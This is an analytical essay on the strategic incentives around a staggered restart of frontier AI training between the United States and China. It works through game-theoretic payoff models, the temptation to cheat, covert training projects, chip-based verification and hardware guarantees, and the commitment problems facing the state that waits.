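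Gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive lead, however. An attacker only needs to beat a particular defence at a particular moment. Coalitions would help against a leader who needed many years to act, but much less against one who could act in weeks.

Graylin also argues that using AI widely matters more than having the best model. Chinese companies' AI is already widely used. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. If he's right, a state that waits to resume training loses little, because most pause proposals would let it keep using and selling the models it already has.

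*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that accidents and disruption will reduce the benefits of AI, so a country that adopts it later but manages the risks better could end up ahead. As an invented example, suppose that advanced AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a month, but the early starter loses 40 of them to accidents and the other country loses 20. If the second country starts six months later, its total gains catch up 24 months after the first country started. The early starter might learn from its accidents and reduce its losses, however, and some of those accidents would also hurt the country that waited.

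One weakness of the adoption argument is that the early starter can adopt AI too, and would have a better model to adopt. This wouldn't matter much if the new model did only slightly more than the old one, but if it could run a factory or a laboratory without people, the waiting state's head start in adopting the older model would be much less useful. Remler also doubts that China has simply chosen adoption over the frontier, and thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power. In Sytsma's simulations, only two of more than 2,000 runs produced a hundredfold gap through the loop between use and better technology without help from self-improvement or extra investment in chips.

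Graylin is probably right about ordinary economic competition over the next few years, where price and adoption matter a lot and the lead in model quality changes often. His argument is less reassuring about a capability that its owner can use once, quickly, against an unprepared rival.

### Head starts that would matter

A head start of months could matter in cyber operations. China already lags by four to seven months in hacking skills, so a six-month American head start would widen the gap to between ten and thirteen months by the time China restarted. China could use its existing models to find and fix weaknesses before then, and each fix would reduce what the new American model could do. The lasting damage would come from what an attacker did in the meantime, such as hiding access in important networks or sabotaging the rival's next training run. An early starter would therefore have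 to act before its advantage shrank, and a waiting state would have good reason to use the pause to strengthen its defences.

In economic competition, a six-month lead would matter only if it compounded for a long time. In the middle of Sytsma's range, a six-month head start leaves the leader's technology about 28% better. If that gap grew only through self-improvement, it would take about 29 years to reach a factor of 100 at 10% a year, and about six years at 50%, the highest rate he considers. Either period would give the waiting state time to notice and respond, though its response might not work at the higher rate.

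A head start would give a state lasting military power only if it lasted long enough to build and deploy something that defeated the rival's nuclear deterrent. That would probably take years, unless AI speeds up factories and weapons testing as much as it speeds up research. A shorter head start could still be dangerous if either government wrongly believed it was enough.

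## Whether a waiting state would do better by breaking the agreement

A government that has agreed to wait can change its mind at any time. Because its rival is already training, the government can see itself falling further behind every month. If it also believes that a lead of months could become permanent, breaking the agreement may look like the cautious choice.

### What a waiting state could do

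A waiting state could:

- comply and restart on the agreed date
- prepare without training, by buying chips, building training environments and strengthening its networks against attack
- withdraw openly
- restart in secret
- join the programme of an ally that is already allowed to train
- threaten to disrupt the early starter's programme unless it stops

A waiting state can prepare while keeping to the agreement. In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, a state that kept adding chips during a six-month wait finished only 2.4 months behind an equal rival.

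Open withdrawal gains a waiting state little when the head start is short. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice. If a state facing a six-month head start gave notice on the day its rival resumed, it would reach its own agreed resumption date six months before the notice ran out. With Finke's four-month notice period, it could resume two months early. A government determined to train sooner would therefore have to ignore the notice period or hide its training.

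Joining an ally's programme takes few resources, but the ally decides what to share. China doesn't really have this option, because none of its partners has a frontier programme.

### Gan's payoffs

Gan puts numbers on the choice between training and waiting. A country's payoff is the value of what it would have if all went well, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus what its own policy costs:

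payoff = (1 − *p*) × (*Y* + share of control × *Z*) − cost

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| *Y* | Value of surviving, apart from any strategic control | 1 |
| *Z* | Extra value of having all the strategic control | 4 |
| χ (chi) | Share of control a country expects from a race | 0.5 |
| *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ | Chance of catastrophe if neither country, one or both train | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
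| *c* | Cost of training | 0.8 |
| *d* | Cost of waiting | 0.2 |

Gan chose all of these values for illustration, and he writes that the 1 and the 4 are not based on evidence. The results below are calculated from his values, so they can show which considerations matter but can't predict what any real government would do.

The worst of the four outcomes for a state is to wait while its rival trains and get no control in return, which gives it (1 − 0.2) × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. An even race gives each side (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0. If both pause, each gets 2.5, and a state that trains alone gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond.

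The risk of discovery deters cheating less in a staggered restart than in a common pause. During a common pause, a state that trains in secret can go from 2.5 to 3.2, but it drops to 1.0 if its rival finds out and resumes too. In a staggered restart, the early starter has already resumed, so it can't threaten to do so in response. The waiting state goes from 0.6 to 1.0 by cheating, whether or not anyone notices. Discovery would deter it only if the agreement added some other penalty, such as sanctions or the loss of a promised benefit.

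### The share that would make waiting worthwhile

Suppose the agreement assures the waiting state a share *s* of control. (How anyone could guarantee this is a separate problem.) The two payoffs are then:

waiting = 0.8 × (1 + 4*s*) − 0.2 = 0.6 + 3.2*s*

racing = 0.6 × (1 + 4χ) − 0.8 = 2.4χ − 0.2

In an even race, χ is 0.5 and racing yields 1.0. Waiting yields the same when *s* is 0.125, so an assured 12.5% of control is as good for the state as an expected 50%.

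The assured share can be so small because racing lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 60% and deducts 0.6 more from the payoff than waiting does. If a second programme added no danger, *p*₂ would be 0.2, an even race would be worth 1.6, and the waiting state would need an assured share of 31%. If training also deducted no more than waiting, the race would be worth 2.2 and the state would need the full 50%.

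| Share expected from a race | Assured share needed, Gan's inputs | If a race adds no danger | If it adds neither danger nor cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 1% | 20% |
| 33% | none | 15% | 33% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 31% | 50% |
| 70% | 27.5% | 51% | 70% |

The second row shows the point where the payoff from racing is exactly 0.6. On Gan's inputs, a state that expected less than a third of control from a race would wait without any compensation. Likewise, cheating would no longer be worth it if keeping a programme secret slowed the work so much that the state could expect only a third of control.

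The value of control, *Z*, also matters a lot. If *Z* were below about 2.7 instead of 4, even an equal rival would wait without a share. As *Z* grows, the share an equal rival needs in order to wait rises towards 37.5% but never exceeds it, because a race always reduces the chance that anyone survives to enjoy control.

If the early starter gave the waiting state 12.5% of control, its own payoff would fall from 3.2 to 2.8. It would still do better than in a race as long as it gave up less than about 69%. But the waiting state would need 59% to be as well off as it was when both countries were paused, and the early starter would prefer the common pause to giving up more than 22%. No share makes both sides prefer a staggered restart to a longer common pause, so a waiting state would have good reason to argue for extending the pause before bargaining over compensation.

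### A wait that ends

Gan's figure of 0.6 is for a state that waits until the contest is over, but in a staggered restart the waiting state eventually trains too. Suppose a six-month delay lowers its expected share of control from 50% to 40%. Waiting and then racing is worth 0.76, compared with 1.0 for breaking the agreement at once. To keep the state in the agreement, the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed the 0.24 difference. Or, if the delay gave researchers time to reduce the danger of the later race from 40% to about 31%, the state would lose nothing by waiting.

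The temptation to cheat should be greatest at the beginning, since five months into a six-month wait, cheating would gain a state only one month. But even one month could look valuable if the early starter's first results are much better than anyone expected.

### Threatening the early starter

A waiting state might also try to stop its rival from training. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers can deter one another from using AI to seek dominance, because each could sabotage the others' projects. They compare this with nuclear deterrence.

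In Gan's terms, a successful threat would return both countries to the common pause, worth 2.5. If a failed threat led to a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, the threat would need about a 44% chance of success to be better than an even race. A government that was more afraid of its rival's training would accept worse odds. So a waiting state that believes AI is dangerous is less likely to train but more likely to threaten its rival.

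Such a threat is hard to reconcile with an agreement that allows the early starter to train. The waiting state would be threatening lawful work, and it would have to judge from outside whether that work had become a bid for dominance. The early starter could threaten the waiting state's data centres in return. Deterrence would be easier to use as a backstop if the agreement specified what the early starter was not allowed to build.

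### Does a second programme add danger?

The gap between 12.5% and 31% comes from one assumption, that the danger doubles when the second country trains. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that it doesn't rise at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two identical countries, each developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work) at either a careful or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful one has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. If one or both accelerate, each country suffers an expected loss *c* from the shared danger.

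When the rival is careful, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 5, *B* is 1 and *x* is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.8. If *c* is smaller than 0.8, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

When the rival is already accelerating, caution is worth 2.2 − *c* to the waiting state in this example and acceleration is worth 3 − *c*. The danger, *c*, is the same either way, so the state gains 0.8 by joining in, however frightened it is. On this model, a state facing an early starter would always break the agreement unless it received something for waiting. This corresponds to the last column of the table above, because a second programme adds neither danger nor cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

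Gan's simulations suggest that the truth could lie anywhere between these assumptions. In his severe scenario, one country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, rising to 80% if a follower six months behind races too. With those risks in the payoff formula, a waiting state would wait without being promised anything in return. In his milder scenario, the risks are 25% and 28%, and a state facing an even race would demand an assured 27% to wait. A follower six months behind may add less danger than an equal would, so these figures don't settle the question for close rivals.

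A third model allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the winner was racing and none if it had paused for safety. (Some of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) They measure the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Their formulas give the following thresholds for a winner-takes-all contest in which both sides know fairly well what it takes to win:

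| | Harm needed to pause when the rival pauses | Harm needed to pause when the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal country | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Country very far behind | 4.2 | 18.7 |

Accepting a staggered restart would thus require an equal country to fear losing control more than five times as much as accepting a common pause would. Uncertainty makes waiting easier. If both sides were twice as unsure about what it takes to win, the figure of 8.9 would fall to 2.2.

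The surprising result in the bottom row depends on Roussel and colleagues' assumption that training itself costs nothing. A distant follower seems to have the least reason to race, but its programme is dangerous only in the unlikely event that it wins, so it risks very little by trying. Once training costs something, as it does in Gan's formula, a country that expected to lose would save its money. I don't see how a real frontier programme could be cheap enough for the bottom row to apply.

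Governments' beliefs about danger matter in most of these models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can race ahead of safety research or slow down to match it. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, while racing forever is unstable when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them.

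### Knowing how far behind one is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that always race and decide only how much speed to give up for safety. The model therefore can't show whether a state would wait, but it does show how recklessly the state would train if it broke the agreement or once its turn came.

Whether a waiting state would do better by breaking the agreement depends on the gap between the two states, on how decisive small advantages are, and on enmity, meaning how much a state loses if its rival wins. In the extreme case where the slightest advantage decides the race and both sides know the gap, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a 10% chance and a gap of 0.45 gives 50%. The chance rises with the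 gap because a leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win, without sacrificing safety as close rivals do.

A head start for the leading state would widen the gap, which could make the race safer if both sides knew how large the gap was. A head start for the follower would bring the two states closer together, which is the most dangerous position in this model. Fear of disaster matters less here than in the work of Roussel and colleagues, because a disaster is never worse than total defeat by a bitter enemy.

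A waiting state that can't see its rival's progress may assume the rival is far ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. An early starter that exaggerated its results to discourage a rival could provoke the same reaction.

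In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were also more likely to choose unsafe development. A high personal risk made them more careful, but some still chose it. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices once the researchers accounted for their position in the race and what had happened earlier. This is weak evidence about governments because the participants were individuals playing a game, but a staggered restart would also leave the waiting state behind.

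### Near-equals, distant followers and middle powers

A near-equal rival has the strongest reason to break the agreement. It can expect about half of the control from a race, and in every model above it either demands compensation or competes. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a similar conclusion about the use of risky technologies. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader, whereas a very hostile one close behind the leader takes the risk.

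It is hard to say whether China is a near-equal or a more distant follower. Its models are only four to seven months behind, but it has received only about 10% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. The difference greatly affects how much control Beijing would need to be assured. On Gan's inputs, it would need 12.5% if it expected 50% from a race, 5% if it expected 40%, and nothing if it expected 30%. Chinese leaders would have good reason to claim that they expected 50% when negotiating, and they may well believe it. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) treats Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that China is no longer just catching up and has become one of the leading AI powers.

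The United States could also be the waiting state, for instance if it let China restart first in exchange for signing. An American government that expected 70% of control from a race would need an assured 27.5%, more than twice what an equally matched state would need, because it would be giving up a better position.

A distant follower usually does better by waiting. If it expected 10% of control from a race, racing would have a value of 0.04 on Gan's inputs and waiting would have a value of 0.6. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some historical support. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to, and that treaty members received help with peaceful nuclear technology. North Korea shows the limits of this reasoning, since a state that feels threatened enough may try to build nuclear weapons anyway. *The IAEA Solution*, another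 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models the same kind of exchange, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of leadership are high, the exchange prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is a certain size.

Middle powers without a frontier programme have even less to gain from training. With an expected 5% share of control, a middle power would get a payoff of −0.08 from a race. It could do better by joining an early starter's programme, since even a 5% share without the cost of training would raise the payoff of waiting from 0.6 to 0.76. Its main complaint about a staggered restart would be that another state's training puts it in danger and it has little say in the decision. Its best outcome is for neither great power to resume training.

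Theft is the exception. A state that steals a finished model doesn't pay for the training run, so a distant follower or a middle power with good hackers could find theft worthwhile even when building its own model would waste money.

### How Beijing reads proposals to slow down

No government has said how it would respond to a staggered restart, but Chinese reactions to a related proposal give some idea. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down and for cooperation with China on pacing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and the use of foreign data centres.

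Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China objected to the restrictions that came with the proposed slowdown. In the quoted remarks, Guo called for all parties to work together but did not say whether China would accept a slowdown.

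Gan's payoffs make that objection easy to understand. Chip controls reduce the share of control that China could win in a race, and under a pause China would also have to stop competing. If the controls worked, China would need less compensation to wait, but it would also have much less reason to trust the country offering it. In the same Associated Press report, which the Los Angeles Times carried, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked from Beijing's side what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has also spoken of Beijing seeing proposed limits as "a trap".

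Chinese officials appear to take the danger seriously too. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China signed, China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, and a Chinese expert's warning about "existential risks" from models that deceive. MIRI wants a halt to frontier training, so it has an interest in finding such signals. Supporting risk management is also very different from agreeing to wait while the United States trains. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that a second programme would add a lot of danger, they would need less in return for waiting.

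### How Washington would view waiting

American leaders would probably find waiting at least as hard. On 13 September, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration had already restricted China's access to chips, partly because of a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. Roussel and colleagues quote an American Enterprise Institute commentary that argued a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

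If a government believed that control was worth far more than anything else, Gan's *Z* would be very large, and the assured share would approach three quarters of what the government expected to win in a race. An American government expecting 70% would then demand an assured share of about 52%. Beijing seems very unlikely to concede more than half of the control over advanced AI in return for going first, so Washington would be much more likely to agree to restart at the same time as China than to wait.

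## Detecting a secret restart in time to respond

A common restart date would reassure Washington and Beijing only if each could detect secret training by the other early enough to act. The response window runs from the start of a secret programme until any action would come too late.

### What inspectors could observe

Chips are the obvious thing to monitor because frontier training needs thousands of them and very few companies make them. According to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), governments could, now or soon, establish how much computing power a country has, how much of it goes to training, roughly where the chips are, and where the training data came from.

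Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Future chips could report their location, which would reduce the need for visits. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

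Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Article VII*, a draft treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It*, would give inspectors continuous access to declared facilities, where they could measure power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the jobs they ran, and inspectors could rerun some of them elsewhere to check the declarations.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could use such records to show that it had complied. Its chips can work only so many hours a month, so if inspectors can confirm how nearly all of those hours were used, too few are left for a forbidden training run. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations would take about 4% of a month's capacity at a site with 10,000 H100s, so inspectors would need records covering more than 96% of the hours to rule it out. A frontier run uses far more computation and would be easier to rule out.

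People can reveal things that instruments can't, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well. Both have long been used in other agreements. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation.

### How confident the proponents are

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the most optimistic figures. According to the summary, about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

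Oxford University's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check sensitive records without leaking them. For some other AI activities, the report expects technical and political obstacles. Scher and Thiergart call verification "likely feasible" for many agreements, even at short notice, but say most methods need years of research first. They consider it difficult to show that known chips aren't doing a large training run, which is the task that matters most here.

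In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling any such system "trustless" because each government would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He also points out that, according to Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet.

These are mostly judgements about what engineers could build. Nobody has tried the full set of methods against a state determined to cheat, so nobody knows how likely detection would be or how long it would take. Officials would also need time to decide whether a discrepancy was an accounting error or a violation, leaving less time to respond.

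### Could a covert project win?

Plan A includes a branch in which China attempts a secret programme. To win, the programme would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough. AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% "in this particular scenario" and concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile.

The estimate depends mainly on a shortage of chips. The group's follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, and the discussion below it give several of the inputs. Assuming that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, the group gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could acquire without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for later detection. The secret project in the story has only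 about 500,000, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, the project with 500,000 chips against 100 million would work at about 7% of normal speed and need about 14 years to make one year's normal progress. With 1.5 million chips, it would need about eight years. But no single developer would own all 100 million. Compared with a developer that owned a quarter of them, the project would need about seven years with 500,000 chips and about four with 1.5 million.

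Three of those four figures are shorter than the eleven years between the story's agreement and its final restart. The check is crude because it ignores worn-out chips, leaked research and the help that better AI gives researchers. Still, it suggests that a covert project might not fail just because it is slow, and that the estimate also depends on inspectors finding the project within several years.

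In the scenario, the agreement begins a year before AI can automate programming, and the group thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began later. The plan also limits new algorithms and lets capability rise mostly through more chips, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. The group reports "substantial uncertainty" and says many of its members had different intuitions.

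A participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* raised the possibility that both governments might know of an extremely efficient algorithm. Each could then run superintelligent systems without the other knowing, and counting chips would no longer provide much evidence of compliance. Another participant thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power.

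A reader of the group's blog argued that China might sign the agreement and cheat just to slow the United States, even if its secret project failed. That goal is a good reason for China to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, because the agreement already slows the United States and getting caught could end it.

Gan's payoffs support the group's conclusion for a common pause. If the project had a 10% chance of success and every failure led to an even race, it would be worth 1.2, compared with 2.5 for complying. But a project that failed only because it was too slow might never be detected, so a government could keep a small one going as insurance.

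### Gan's condition for a common pause

Gan asks how much monitoring would deter a country from training in secret, and whether both countries would pay for it. With the payoffs from the previous section, a country that cheats can expect:

3.2 × chance of escaping discovery + 1.0 × chance of discovery

The expected payoff of a secret restart is no better than the 2.5 from complying once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Four independent monitoring methods could reach that level even if each had only a 10% chance of finding a secret programme during the response window, because together they would have a 34% chance.

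Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of discovery within it is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%,

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

So halving the response window doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, another of Gan's illustrative inputs. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing and won't pay more than that, which means that

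*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.056

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

For a secret advance by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart. Catch-up time shrinks during the pause as the follower adds chips, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. For a secret advance by the leader, Gan fixes the window at 12 months.

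| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost exceeds the gain after month 18.9. After two years, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay them to do it. An inspection standard that was good enough at the start would also become inadequate over time. If the follower began training secretly at month 12 and inspectors took ten months to detect it, the follower would already have passed the leader.

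The price of monitoring and the speed of the response both make a large difference:

| Price of monitoring | Shortest workable window | Cooperation lasts until, with an instant response | With a two-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Gan's figure | 3.45 months | month 31.8 | month 25.4 |
| Gan's figure | 6.89 months | month 18.9 | month 10.9 |
| Double Gan's figure | 13.79 months | never | never |

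The top row stops at month 31.8 because by then a secret programme could no longer catch up before Gan's 36-month pause is due to end. Faster growth in computing power would make these dates earlier. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation at Gan's price would last only until month 10.9.

Deterring a calculating government is also much easier than reliably catching one. At the 32% threshold, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause. Governments that wanted that much certainty would need far cheaper methods than Gan assumes.

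### Close rivals have less time

The leader has a long window in Gan's main example because the follower does so little research of its own. With the stronger followers considered earlier, cooperation lasts only until month 8.0 if the follower researches at 27% of the leader's speed, and until month 2.5 at 42%. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until roughly month 25 in the first case and month 18 in the second, judging by the intermediate values he gives.

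A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at Gan's price the agreement could never begin. At half that price it could begin, but his equations imply it would last only about five months.

If the two countries also have equal models, either would be ahead as soon as it trained in secret, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating if any lead is decisive. If a decisive lead requires 12 months of progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, or until month 17.2 at the slower growth rate in Epoch AI's chip sales figures.

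How long cooperation lasts also depends on what the countries expect from a race. If the leader expected to get 55% of control from a race, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and cooperation would last until month 10.8. If the leader expected 60%, cooperation would end at month 2.9.

Finally, the threat to restart has to be believable. In Gan's severe scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. Six months of safety research lower that risk enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In his milder scenario, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost at once.

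All these dates come from invented payoffs, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable finding is that a pause is easiest to maintain early on, between unequal countries, when monitoring is cheap and governments can respond quickly.

### A staggered restart without the threat

During a common pause, a 32% chance of discovery is enough because the rival's restart would cut a cheat's payoff by 2.2. An early starter no longer has that threat, and any penalty that replaces it works only if

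chance of discovery × penalty > gain from cheating

In the previous section's example of a wait that ends, a state that restored an even race by cheating gained 0.24. If the chance of discovery were 32%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.75, or three quarters of what an even race is worth, to deter this. At 90%, a penalty of 0.27 would be enough. A staggered restart therefore needs better detection, harsher penalties or both.

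The early starter could stop sharing the benefits of its new models. It could do this quickly and would lose little, so the threat is believable, but the threat works only if the waiting state had been receiving something valuable. If the benefits were worth 0.4 on Gan's scale, the threat of losing them would deter cheating when the chance of discovery was above 60%.

Cutting off chips would be slower, because the waiting state could keep using the chips it had. In Gan's full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by only 1.3 months, even when the restriction starts on the first day. The United States would also have less to withhold if China was already replacing American chips with its own. Sanctions could cover much more trade, but they would take time to hurt and would depend on other countries joining in.

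The early starter could also train faster. Doubling the share of its chips used for research would raise its speed by 41% under Gan's square-root rule. In his model, a country at full speed already uses half its chips this way, so doubling the share would leave none for customers or safety work. This response is a poor threat because it would make the race more dangerous for both countries.

Monitoring is also harder to pay for than in a common pause, where each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, or 3.0 between them. In the example of a wait that ends, the early starter gains 0.24 over an even race and the waiting state loses 0.24, so the two have no joint gain to spend on inspectors. If the delay made the later race safe enough for the waiting state to lose nothing, the early starter would gain about 0.55. The cheapest monitoring in the first table costs the two countries 1.7. Monitoring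 a six-month wait should cost less, but the early starter would probably have to pay for nearly all of it.

### A moving target

A secret programme also has less to gain because the early starter keeps advancing. The leader in Gan's main example would keep its lead even if it used only 0.86% of its chips for research. If the follower researched at 32% of the leader's speed, the earlier estimate based on company spending, the leader would need to use about 5%. An early starter that had resumed frontier training would use well over either share, so if it discovered a secret programme late, it would find its rival closer than it had thought, but not ahead.

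A secret restart would also have to be large to be worthwhile, which makes it easier to detect. The 0.24 gain assumes that cheating restores an even race. That would take a large part of the waiting state's chips, and most of those would be in data centres that inspectors visit. By the square-root rule, a programme with 1% of the early starter's research chips would work at a tenth of the early starter's speed. Few governments would risk sanctions for the 18 or so days' worth of progress it would make during a six-month head start.

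Inspectors who only counted chips could miss illicit copying, which takes few chips and would probably help a waiting state most. Inspectors would also need to know how the waiting state's models had improved, and the state that restarted first would need to guard its own models.

Much of this protection disappears if the leading state waits instead. If the United States let China restart first, a secret American programme would start in the lead, with access to most of the world's AI chips. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States would need if China were the one waiting.

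If a follower with few hidden chips waits only briefly, the moving target probably matters more than losing the threat to restart. Losing that threat matters more if a near-equal waits a long time, because that state has a lot to gain from breaking the agreement and may not mind being found out.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

Hardware could make the response less dependent on a government's decision. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart write that the processor could record samples of the chip's memory for inspectors or control which other chips it connects to. In their description, both would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

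A 2025 paper on these guarantees argues that the first defector's gain depends on the kind of agreement. If the agreement relies on devices that only report what chips do, a state that breaks it can use all its chips at once, and its advantage lasts until the rival notices and responds. If the devices enforce rules both countries have approved, the defector would first have to replace its chips or free them from the rules. If this took each country four months and the rival noticed and started after one month, the defector's advantage would last only a month.

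If countries restart at different times, the devices that enforce the agreement could include each country's restart date in their rules. The waiting state could then not use its declared chips for a large training run before its turn, so the agreement would depend less on penalties after a violation. But anyone able to change the rules could also extend the wait. Beijing would have little reason to accept such devices unless its chips were certain to become available on the agreed date without further consent from Washington.

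## Assurances that could make waiting acceptable

An early starter might not keep its promises after the restart, just as Washington might not send an unlocking code it had promised to send later. Before the restart, the early starter needs its rival's signature and can offer generous terms. Six months later, it may be the stronger country and able to choose which of those terms to honor.

### The commitment problem

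Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) reasons in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, because war is destructive, there is always a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. They can still fail to reach one because nobody can hold a state to its word, and the danger is greatest when shifts in power are large and fast. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, both states would like the rising one to promise not to exploit its later strength, but both know the promise "would be worthless" once that state dominates.

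Powell's basic payoffs show how a country that loses power can be left with a worse settlement. Suppose two countries share a benefit worth 1 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. A country with an even chance of winning expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year from war, so it will accept any settlement worth at least that. If its chance of winning falls to 20%, it expects only 0.16, and the stronger country no longer has to offer it more than that.

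If the example runs for ten years and power shifts after the first, the declining country gets 4.0 in total by fighting at once. If it waits, its rival can concede at most the whole benefit in the first year, and nine more years at 0.16 bring the total to 2.44, so no advance concession is large enough to make waiting better. If the country's chance of winning fell only to 45%, waiting could yield up to 4.24, and an advance concession could be enough. Waiting can match fighting as long as that chance falls no lower than about 42%.

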